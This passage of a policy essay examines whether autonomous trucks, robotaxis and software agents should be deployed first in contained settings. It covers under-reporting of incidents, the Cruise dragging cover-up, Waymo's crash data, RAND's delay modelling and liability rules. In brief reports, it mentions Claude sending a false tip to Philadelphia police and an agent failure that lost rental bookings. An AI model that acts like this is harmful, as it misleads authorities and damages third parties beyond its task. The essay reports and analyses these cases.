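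Mine A has a third as many reports as the other mine but 50% more events. Its manager could show investors the top row without lying. Suppose Mine A then hires a better safety manager, who cuts events from 50 to 40 and persuades workers to report 60% of them. The number of reports rises from 10 to 24, so the mine looks more than twice as dangerous even though it has become safer.

Nobody publishes the middle row, and estimating it takes a second source. Suppose a government register lists 600 injuries and an insurer lists 500, with 300 on both lists. The register includes 300 of the insurer's 500, or 60%. If it includes the same share of all injuries, there were 600 ÷ 0.6 = 1,000 of them, and 200 are on neither list. Statisticians call this method capture–recapture, after a way of counting fish. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make an injury more likely to be on the other. In practice,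 a worker who tells the insurer has often told the boss too, in which case the true total is higher than the estimate.

Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, used this method to estimate that about 15% of Swedish injuries in 2013 went unreported among workers with secure jobs and about 23% among those with precarious ones. Mines and oilfields use many contractors, some of whom may worry more about future work than permanent employees do.

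American estimates vary far more. *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies, in which between 20% and 91% of injured or ill workers had not told their managers or claimed compensation. Most of the studies were of health care staff, and how often nurses report needle pricks is a poor guide to how often mechanics report crushed hands. Earlier research cited in *Analyzing Workers’ Compensation Claims and Payments Made* found that, in six states, official statistics missed almost 340,000 injuries that kept people off work, compensation systems missed over 180,000, and both missed about 69,000.

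Serious injuries are less likely to go unrecorded. In an Australian survey cited in *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia*, 35.9% of people injured at work in 2010 received compensation, against 80% of those who were off work for more than a week. These figures measure payment, which is not quite the same as reporting. Even some deaths go unrecorded, though. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites a comparison with coroners' records in which a third of Australian work-injury deaths between 1989 and 1992 were missing from the records of both the safety authorities and the compensation agencies.

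None of these figures comes from a site with driverless trucks, where reporting may well be better. A truck records its own hard braking, so that record doesn't depend on a worker who may fear losing their job. Unreported incidents at these sites are more likely to involve people nearby, such as a technician who strains a shoulder or a driver who cuts in front of a truck and tells nobody. Late reports also distort the counts. New South Wales had 16% fewer notifications in late 2025 than in the quarter before, but its regulator was also complaining that reports of psychological illness were arriving months late, some by more than a year.

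### Public roads hide things too

The natural reply is that places the public does see aren't very open either. In October 2025, two Teslas stopped completely on freeways, one in Florida and one in Arizona, and vehicles hit both from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how the news site Electrek matched the crashes to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA, which listed the driver-assistance software as verifiably on. Tesla had blacked out the account of what happened, the software version and whether the car was where the software was meant to work.

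Those are the three fields that NHTSA lets companies claim as business secrets. The cars were not autonomous agents, since their drivers were supposed to be watching the road, but a driverless truck's owner can ask for the same redactions. The Texas transport department and Consumer Reports (2026), among others, raised concerns with NHTSA about the public data. The agency replied that it can't share confidential material even with state governments, but will keep reviewing what companies mark as confidential.

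Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, omitted the fact that one of its taxis had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, which is more serious than omitting a software version. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit the pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her as it tried to pull over.

More than a hundred Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's DMV the next day. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play the full video over a bad internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA also left it out. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted to federal prosecutors that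 it had filed a false report. By the end of 2024, General Motors had stopped funding the taxis.

A far milder case occurred in Switzerland on 26 February 2026, when someone drove into the back of an automated test vehicle queuing in traffic in the Furttal, near Zurich. Nobody was hurt. The Machine Record's *An automated-driving test vehicle standing in a queue in the Furttal* traces the event to a list that the Swiss roads office, FEDRO, released on 30 November after a freedom-of-information request. The list doesn't record whether the vehicle was driving itself at the time. FEDRO can demand all the data from a trial, but the trial reports it publishes come from the companies that run the trials, as FEDRO's *Findings from pilot trials with automated vehicles* explains. FEDRO could therefore know a great deal about the trial that residents along the route did not.

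Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police took more than two months to come out, although the form was on a public website.

| Event | What outsiders did not know | Time until it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, San Francisco | The taxi had dragged the pedestrian | 22 days |
| Claude, Philadelphia | An AI had sent the tip | More than two months |
| Test vehicle, Furttal | The collision was on the trial's record | Nine months |
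| Tesla, Florida | The reported fatal crash was this one, with driver assistance on | Almost 11 months |

Four cases are too few to establish an average, and all four became public, but they do show what kind of incident stays hidden. A company can withhold the cause of a crash on a public road, or part of the story, but it can hardly hide the crash itself. Cruise's crash involved an injured woman, another driver, a fire crew and two government agencies. Electrek could match Tesla's redacted reports to other records of two freeway deaths. The police in Philadelphia would probably never have learned that an AI sent their tip if Anthropic had kept quiet. The only record of a near miss on a lease road at night may be the truck's own.

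Anthropic's disclosure deserves some credit, because neither the EU's definition of a serious incident nor California's clearly covers a tip that nobody acted on. But when reporting depends on companies volunteering embarrassing failures, the most honest companies will report the most and look the worst.

### Trust and trustworthiness

A machine is trustworthy if it does what people rely on it to do, but people may trust a machine that is not trustworthy or distrust one that is. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that increasing trust is the wrong aim, because swindlers can do that too. She argues that people should trust only what deserves it, and that they need evidence they can check to do so. On her view, a mining company that wins the public's trust with a film of gleaming trucks has achieved nothing worthwhile.

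Agents can become more trustworthy through use that the public does not see. If Kodiak finds a sticking valve on a truck in the Permian Basin, it can prevent the same fault on Interstate 45. But the premise also requires people to trust the trucks because of their record, and that depends on who has seen the record.

The operator sees the most. Atlas, with its own money at stake, kept adding driverless trucks after watching the first few work. Its trust in their ability to haul sand is well founded, but it has less reason to study how they would drive around passenger cars. Suppliers can also know a lot, and they don't always reach the same conclusion, as PACCAR showed when it requested observers in Aurora's trucks.

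Insurers see claims, which can include small losses that never reach a regulator. They learn little about near misses because nobody files claims for them. Regulators can see near misses where the law lets them, as in Western Australia. NHTSA can open an investigation and demand mileage figures, but it does so after it already suspects a problem.

The public mostly has to rely on these groups to decide what to trust. Popa reports that the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's supervised driving system in April 2026 and sealed the safety review behind the decision at Tesla's request. A Dutch cyclist who feels safe beside such a car is trusting the authority. That can be reasonable, since most people trust aircraft on the same basis, but when an aircraft crashes, aviation authorities publish detailed accounts of what went wrong.

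Silence alone is weak evidence that a fleet is safe. Suppose a resident of Dallas thinks an oilfield fleet is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, where a safe fleet has a 10% chance of a serious accident in any year and a dangerous one has a 60% chance. If every serious accident becomes public, a year without news of one is 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25 times as likely with a safe fleet as with a dangerous one. After such a year, the resident should be 69% sure that the fleet is safe.

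If only one accident in five becomes public, the chance of hearing nothing is 98% for the safe fleet and 88% for the dangerous one. The ratio is about 1.1, so the resident should be only 53% sure that the fleet is safe. Driverless haul trucks have gone more than ten years without a publicly confirmed death, which is some evidence of safety because deaths in Australian mines are hard to hide today. A lack of reported near misses on private roads is almost no evidence, since nobody would expect to hear of them.

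### Does one machine's record change trust in another?

Good work in mines does not appear to have won over the public. AAA, the American motoring club, surveys roughly a thousand adults each year. The share of drivers who said they would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them fell from 15% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, stayed there in 2024 and rose to 13% in 2025. The fall came while the number of autonomous haul trucks was growing fast. It also came months before Cruise's crash, so the best-known failure on a public road can't explain it. National opinion seems to follow something other than the technology's record, perhaps the general mood about technology.

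People who share the street with the machines may follow the record more closely. In September 2023 a poll by GrowSF, a local political group, found that 44% of San Francisco voters supported driverless taxis in the city. By July 2025 the figure was 67%. In between, Cruise had left and Waymo's taxis had become a common sight. Voters may have come to like the rides without trusting the taxis more. Still, this is the largest recent shift in favour of the machines, and it happened where the public could see them.

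Familiarity doesn't always build trust, though. For a 2025 study with KPMG, Nicole Gillespie of Melbourne Business School and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries the team had also surveyed in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, AI use had risen, but people had become less trusting and more worried. The team surveyed different people each time, so the results can't show how using AI affected any one person's opinion.

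Experiments show that bad behaviour by one machine counts against others. Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis ran two for *The AI Double Standard* (2025). In the first, 720 people read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that behaved well or badly. Those who read about bad behaviour thought worse of the assistant and of all assistants of its kind, and the effect was about as large for humans as for chatbots. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and was described simply as an AI or a human. Bad behaviour still made people think worse of AIs as a group, but not of humans as a group.

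Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung had found something similar in government services. In 13 studies published in 2023, with 3,724 participants, they told people about a mistake in one programme, such as a wrongly calculated benefit. People told that an algorithm had made the mistake expected another algorithm to fail more than people told that an official had made it expected another official to fail. The researchers' explanation is that most people see AI systems as alike but officials as individuals.

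Both sets of experiments used short written stories, and Manoli and colleagues asked about moral character more than about safety. Neither set tested whether a good record in one place raises trust somewhere else, which is the half of the premise a developer would care about most. There appears to be no published experiment that gives people the safety record of a mine's trucks and then asks about trucks on the highway. The closest evidence from real sites comes from drivers at Australian mines who came to trust the trucks too much, but those drivers, unlike the public, had watched the trucks every day.

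On this evidence, a scandal in a mine or a server room would probably damage trust in agents everywhere, while years of quiet success there would do little to build it. That gives companies a reason to be careful in places the public doesn't see, but also a reason to keep failures there quiet, which costs less than being careful.

### What disclosure would settle

The best case for earned trust is Western Australia. Mines there must report a truck that fails to stop even if it hits nothing, which is more than NHTSA requires of any company on a freeway. The regulator can send inspectors, and workers have unions. It is better for a truck's strangest failures to happen around trained people and an inspector than around a school bus. Cruise failed in public with millions watching, and that did not make the company more open.

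The argument that harm is hidden is strongest for oilfield lease roads. Nobody has to report a near miss, the witnesses mostly work for the operator or its contractors, and the developer chooses which figures to release and when. A company that had 50 close calls there and one that had none could publish the same press release. Company servers are more like lease roads than mines, because the people an agent harms may never learn that an agent was involved.

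So the sixth premise fails as a general claim. It is partly true of mines with a strong regulator, which learns of most serious failures even if the public doesn't, and there is little to support it on private roads or servers. That could change with a fairly short list of disclosures:

- hours and miles with nobody aboard, separated by type of road;
- every collision, loss of control, unplanned stop and remote intervention, under definitions that stay the same from year to year;
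- injuries for each group of workers, including contractors;
- the software version in each case, so that readers can tell an old fault from a current one.

Someone also has to measure the reporting rate. An outside auditor could draw 500 hard-braking events at random from the trucks' logs and look for them in the company's incident database. If 450 should be there and only 90 are, the company records 20% of what it should, and its published incident rate should be multiplied by five. This audit costs little because the logs already exist. For a software agent, the auditor could sample the log of actions that reached other people's systems and check how many of the harmful ones the operator had noticed.

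Companies will object that full disclosure would give secrets to rivals and discourage workers from admitting mistakes. The second objection is more serious, because a rule that names and punishes people would reduce the reporting it was meant to increase. Aviation addresses this problem with confidential reporting. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports from pilots and others about mistakes and close calls, removed the names, and put the accounts in a database that anyone can search. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. A similar scheme for driverless trucks could publish what the truck did without identifying the mechanic involved.

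Years with few reported failures would justify some trust if the audited records showed that failures were becoming rarer and that operators were recording nearly all of them. But if most of the logged events were missing from the database, the good record would be the result of poor bookkeeping or deliberate omission.

A survey would be enough to test whether people would respond to the record. Researchers could show some residents along Interstate 45 an audited record from the oilfield, show others the company's own announcement, and ask everyone how willing they are to drive beside the trucks. They could also vary how good the audited record is to see whether people notice the difference.

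## The cost of waiting, and liability as an alternative

Building an audited safety record takes years, and people keep driving and crashing in the meantime. The seventh premise of operator-first ordering is that keeping agents away from the public for that long prevents more harm to the public than it causes. This premise is false for an agent that is already safer than the person it would replace, because delaying it leads to more injuries among the bystanders the delay is meant to protect.

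### The RAND argument for starting early

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, modelled American road deaths under 500 sets of assumptions to estimate how waiting for safer self-driving cars would affect the number of lives saved. Launching early saved more lives in the long run under all 500. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them. In one, cars 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, do 80% of the country's driving after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. Buyers then take them up faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

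By this reasoning, even a short delay could lead to many deaths. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. Cars that were 90% safer and did 80% of the driving would prevent roughly 27,000 deaths a year. If a one-year delay also delayed every later stage of the rollout by a year, the country would have one fewer year of that benefit before 2070, and so roughly 27,000 more deaths, even though the cars would have saved almost nobody in 2020 itself. The loss would be smaller if buyers later made up for the delay, as they partly do in RAND's late scenario.

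The early scenario starts with cars that are already safer than human drivers, so it doesn't support launching cars that are more dangerous. Kalra and Groves also expected the cars to learn largely from driving on public roads, and they acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause more deaths than anything else, so the best launch date was probably between those in the early and late scenarios. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a developer of driverless vehicles, and said this had not influenced the work.

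No such car went on sale in 2020. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix that year, and its taxis now provide much better evidence than any forecast.

### Waymo's record on city streets

By June 2026 Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo compares the number of crashes they were in, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

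| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The last three rows matter most for the seventh premise because they mostly count bystanders. If a regulator had confined these taxis to mines until 2026, about 180 more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists might have been hurt.

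Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, so other researchers can check them. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles, and exclude freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, then raises the human injury figure because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct for unreported serious injuries, so the 95% reduction may be slightly too low.

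An outside study also found the taxis safer than human drivers, but by a smaller margin. In *Rise of the machines*, a study supported by the insurers' institute IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' autonomous cars between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The comparison covered about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human ones, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication.

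The results varied by city. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* lists crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. The rate in Austin was 4% higher, based on a handful of crashes. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The two analyses count different crashes in different years and use different comparisons. Teoh and colleagues compare taxis working mostly in San Francisco itself with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, which probably makes the taxis look worse. Waymo's adjusted human crash rate for San Francisco is more than three times its rate for Phoenix, so its 90% figure depends heavily on whether the adjustment is right.

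Nearly half of the 64 crashed taxis were empty. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, which lowers the injury count without making the car safer for pedestrians. Empty cars also add traffic, and Teoh and colleagues note that enough extra traffic could cancel the benefit. With a crash rate 68% lower, the taxis would have to drive about three times as many miles as the cars they replaced before crashes increased.

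Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the national average of one death per 90 million miles, human drivers would have had about three over the same distance.

None of this shows that another company's first car would be as safe. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, after years of tests with safety drivers. Its record is evidence that a company doesn't need to start in a mine or an oilfield, but also that a slow start on public streets can work.

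### California's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo taxis drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). On Interstate 280, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's DMV barred the taxis from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101 and the cars had hit nothing.

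Waymo then stopped all freeway driving, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt of the year.

The 82% figure doesn't undermine the DMV's freeway ban, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. Road crews rely on drivers to respect a line of cones, and a car that drives well among pedestrians may still fail to recognise a closed lane. The ban also shows that a regulator can act on near misses, and can keep the taxis off freeways while allowing them on city streets, where their record is good. It could still lead to injuries if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often on the same freeways. Without a freeway comparison, nobody can say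 whether the ban makes freeways safer overall.

### Could driving yourself become wrong?

Some philosophers think safer machines would change what people may do as well as what companies may sell. In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey argue that driving an ordinary car will become impermissible once autonomous cars are as easy to obtain, cost about the same, serve people's purposes as well, and put others at less risk.

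Bhargava and Berkey argue that drunk driving is wrong because the driver could have reached the same destination with much less danger to others and little extra trouble. They think someone who drives when a safer car would do the same job for the same price makes the same choice. They would count even 5% or 10% more risk to others as significant. They don't think the pleasure of driving is an excuse, since people can enjoy it on private roads and racetracks. They would let the state ban sales of new ordinary cars, while giving people who can't afford a replacement time to change.

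These conditions are far from being met. Bhargava and Berkey are writing about cars that can drive anywhere, whereas Waymo's taxis serve parts of some cities. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a careful driver may put others at much less risk than Waymo's comparison suggests. But their argument does imply that a regulator who keeps a safer car off the market takes on much of the responsibility for the avoidable injuries, because drivers then have no alternative and do nothing wrong.

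The same principle counts against launching too soon. If human drivers can do the work at a similar cost, a company should not replace them with a significantly more dangerous machine, even for a year.

### Three schedules over five years

Suppose human drivers injure 100 people a year in a city. A company could replace all the drivers with agents now, or first run the agents for one or three years in a contained setting where they injure nobody. All the numbers are invented.

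| Year | Human drivers only | Launch now | One contained year | Three contained years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 130 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| 5 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 500 | 370 | 350 | 430 |

One contained year gives the lowest total, but not by much. To see what the result depends on, let x be the injuries in the first year of an immediate launch and c the injuries in the first public year after one contained year. The totals are then x + 240 and c + 280, so the contained year is better only if

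x − c > 40

In the table, x − c is 130 − 70 = 60. Waiting would be worse by 10 injuries if experience in the contained setting carried over badly and c were 100, and by 40 if nothing carried over and c were 130.

The starting point matters even more. The agents never cause fewer than 60 injuries a year, so c can't be below 60, and a contained year reduces injuries only if x is above 100, meaning the agents would start out more dangerous than people. RAND's early cars would start at 90, so on these assumptions any delay would increase injuries.

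Each further year of containment adds 40 injuries, because 100 happen in a year that could have had 60, so three years of containment turn a gain into a loss. The gain also depends on containment working as well as the table assumes. If workers suffered more than 20 injuries during the contained year, the advantage over launching now would disappear.

A small public launch might do as well as either. If agents with the same initial risk did 1% of the driving in the first year, they would raise that year's injuries from 100 to 100.3. Suppose the company learned enough that injuries fell to 70 when it expanded in the second year, and to 60 a year after that. The total would be 350.3, almost the same as with a contained year. This is closer to what Waymo did, and it reveals problems with pedestrians that testing in a mine would not. But the first people hurt could still be strangers.

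The seventh premise therefore holds for agents that are still worse than the people they would replace, if a short contained stage removes most of the difference. It fails for agents that are already safer. Regulators often won't know which kind they have, so they have reason to run a short trial to find out, but not a long one.

Suppose the only choices were to launch now or wait three years. Launching now would prevent 60 injuries over the five years, despite the 130 injuries in the first year. If the risk were spread evenly over a million residents, each person's chance of injury over that time would fall from 430 in a million to 370 in a million. Everyone could therefore expect to benefit, which is a reasonable answer to the objection that nobody asked the residents.

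The answer is weaker if the risk is uneven. A resident who moves away after a year gets only the extra danger, and people who walk downtown might bear most of it. The 130 also comes first, while the 60 a year is a forecast. If the improvement never came and the city withdrew the agents after a year, the total would be 530, worse than never launching. And since one contained year would result in 350 injuries, with no year worse than today, the 130 is hard to justify.

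### Making operators pay instead

Under a different policy, companies could deploy agents wherever they liked, in any order, and would pay for the harm. The effect depends on the liability rule.

Under negligence, an operator pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the operator pays for the harm its agent causes, even if the operator took reasonable care. Either rule can come with compulsory insurance, so that there is money to pay the victim.

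Negligence and strict liability can both make an operator careful, but the economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that they differ in how much of an activity people choose to do. Suppose a delivery robot still causes an average of 50 cents of harm per delivery after its operator has taken every worthwhile precaution. Each delivery earns the operator a profit of 30 cents and has no other benefit. Under negligence, a careful operator owes nothing and makes the delivery, leaving society 20 cents worse off. Under strict liability, the operator would have to pay for the harm and would lose 20 cents, so it doesn't make the delivery.

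Liability is a serious alternative to operator-first ordering because it could produce much the same order without a regulator choosing one. An insurer that had to pay for every injury would charge more for a robot on a crowded pavement than for a truck on a lease road. Companies would have a reason to start where premiums were low, but a company with a very safe machine could start in the city.

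However, strict liability can also make an operator wait too long. In the five-year example, an operator that launches now pays for 370 injuries. If it waits a year, it pays for only the 250 that its agents then cause. Waiting saves the operator 120 payments but prevents only 20 injuries, because the operator owes nothing for the 100 people human drivers injure in the meantime. Making human drivers pay for all the harm they cause would help, since ordinary driving would then cost more and customers would pay more for a safer alternative.

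### Too many agents when outsiders' losses are free

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models data breaches at a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it. Wider deployment raises output but also makes a breach more likely and more damaging. For every dollar a breach costs the firm, it costs outsiders e dollars, so the total loss to society is (1 + e) times the firm's own. Outsiders bear e ÷ (1 + e) of that total, or 50% when e is 1.

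When losses are large enough to make protection worth buying, the best level of deployment is

θ + μ + 1 − 2√(Lθ)

Here θ is the AI's capability, μ is how ready the organisation is to use it, and L is the severity of the losses that the decision-maker takes into account. L is λ, the firm's own losses, when the firm chooses, and (1 + e)λ at the level that is best for society. In Choi's illustration for financial services, θ and μ are both 2, λ is 1.25 and e is 1. The second row below adds a case where the firm pays for half of outsiders' losses.

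| Who bears or controls what | Deployment | Security spending per unit deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pays only its own losses | 1.84 | 0.58 |
| Firm also pays half of outsiders' losses | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| Firm pays everyone's losses | 0.53 | 1.24 |
| Regulator limits deployment; firm pays only its own losses | 0.26 | 0.58 |

In this model, a firm that ignores outsiders' losses deploys about three and a half times as much AI as would be best for society and protects it less than half as well. Making the firm pay for everyone's losses corrects both mistakes. If deployment is limited instead, the firm still spends too little on security, so the limit has to be 0.26, compared with 0.53 under full liability. Full liability is therefore better than a limit, and society gets more use out of the AI.

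The numbers are illustrative. Choi scales the severity of losses from survey data on breach costs but assumes the values of e. The model also assumes that the harm comes from breaches and that money fully measures it, so it can't be used to determine how many trucks belong on a highway. The mechanism still applies to other agents, because a firm that pays for too little of the harm will both deploy too much and protect too little.

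### Where liability falls short

An operator can pay for everyone's losses only if it has the money. Suppose a company worth $5 million runs an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the company can lose at most $5 million, so its expected payment is $5,000 a year. It would therefore refuse to spend $20,000 on a precaution that would remove the danger.

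Compulsory insurance solves this if the cover is large enough and the insurer can check the precaution. The cover is often too small. US rules have required most interstate freight trucks to carry $750,000 of cover since the 1980s, which is less than the $979,000 average cost of one critical injury. California requires companies that want a permit for autonomous vehicles to have $5 million of cover, which would pay for several such injuries but not for all those caused by a truck hitting a full bus.

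Liability also requires someone to trace the harm to an operator. A person hit by a driverless truck knows whom to sue, but the owner of a website overwhelmed by a stranger's program often doesn't. If victims can identify the operator in only one case in five, operators pay an average of 20 cents for each dollar of harm. Courts could in theory multiply damages by five, but a small company that could barely pay the ordinary award couldn't pay the larger one.

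Victims may not even know that anything went wrong. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of agents' work is falling faster than the cost of having people check it, so firms profit from deploying unchecked agents while hidden losses build up elsewhere. They recommend liability rules that make firms pay for rare, very large losses, together with public investment in checking. Without that investment, liability would have little effect, because nobody can claim for an error that nobody has found.

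When an agent kills someone, damages go to the relatives, and in much of the United States they depend heavily on the income and support the relatives have lost. An operator may owe far less for killing a retired person who lived alone than for killing a young parent. If operators respond only to what they owe, they will take too little care around the retired person. Higher awards could correct the incentive, but they would not compensate the person who died. This is the best reason to keep a limit on risk in advance, even where operators are rich and easy to find.

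### What the law and insurers cover

The law on liability for AI agents is still piecemeal. The European Union has rewritten its product liability rules so that software, including AI, counts as a product. The new rules cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The rules cover death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but they exclude data used for professional purposes, so they would not have helped the car rental firms that lost their bookings in the PocketOS failure. A separate proposal to make it easier to sue for harm caused by AI lost support, and the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

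Britain has the simplest rule for victims, who don't have to find out how the software failed before they are paid. Under a 2018 law, when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or whoever else was at fault.

The United States relies mostly on state law, which combines negligence with strict liability for defective products. Courts have not settled when a software agent counts as a product. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously, but the person suing still has to prove the rest of the case. American courts also generally don't let people recover purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness, which excludes many of the people a software agent is likely to harm. A renter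 stranded by a lost booking might have a claim against the rental firm, but probably not against the company that ran the agent.

Insurers have started to exclude some of these risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drawn up a much broader "absolute" AI exclusion for some other business policies. Insurers at Lloyd's of London, by contrast, began backing specialist policies for failures of AI tools in 2025. But a small firm that relies on its ordinary policy may have no cover for its agent, which brings back the problem of the operator that can't pay.

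Insurers make money by taking on risks they can price, so their exclusion of AI agents suggests that they don't yet have the records to price this risk. A law that made insurance compulsory now might stop useful agents along with dangerous ones.

### Combining liability with an order

A contained stage could produce the records that insurers lack. Strict liability could then govern how widely and how carefully an operator deploys the agent.

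*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a more elaborate combination. People affected by an agent pay into one fund to support its operation or another to stop it. If support is strong enough, the agent receives a limited budget of computing power, up to a safety ceiling set by outside evaluators. The operator posts a bond that it can lose if the agent does harm, and in return the scheme caps the operator's liability as long as it stays within the authorised limits.

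The scheme gives more weight to the number of supporters than to how much they pay. In one example, five supporters paying 4 units each outweigh one objector paying 36. This stops a rich objector from buying a veto, but it could let five people who each gain a little overrule a neighbour who might lose a lot. The scheme needs a definite group of people to consult, so it suits a housing cooperative better than a highway. Chandra and colleagues also exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm, which rules out any agent with a real chance of killing someone.

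The proposed liability cap would leave victims to bear any harm above it unless somebody else pays. A public compensation fund could cover the excess, but the operator would then have less reason to prevent the worst accidents.

A simpler combination would let insurers decide when the contained stage ends. An operator could move its agent into a public setting once an insurer agreed to cover, with its own money, all the harm there up to the worst plausible accident. Getting that cover might take only weeks for a company with a very safe agent, but a company whose trucks kept running off the road might never get it. The regulator would still need to set a separate limit on deaths, because an insurer can offer a low premium for an agent that is likely to kill people if the compensation for their deaths is low.
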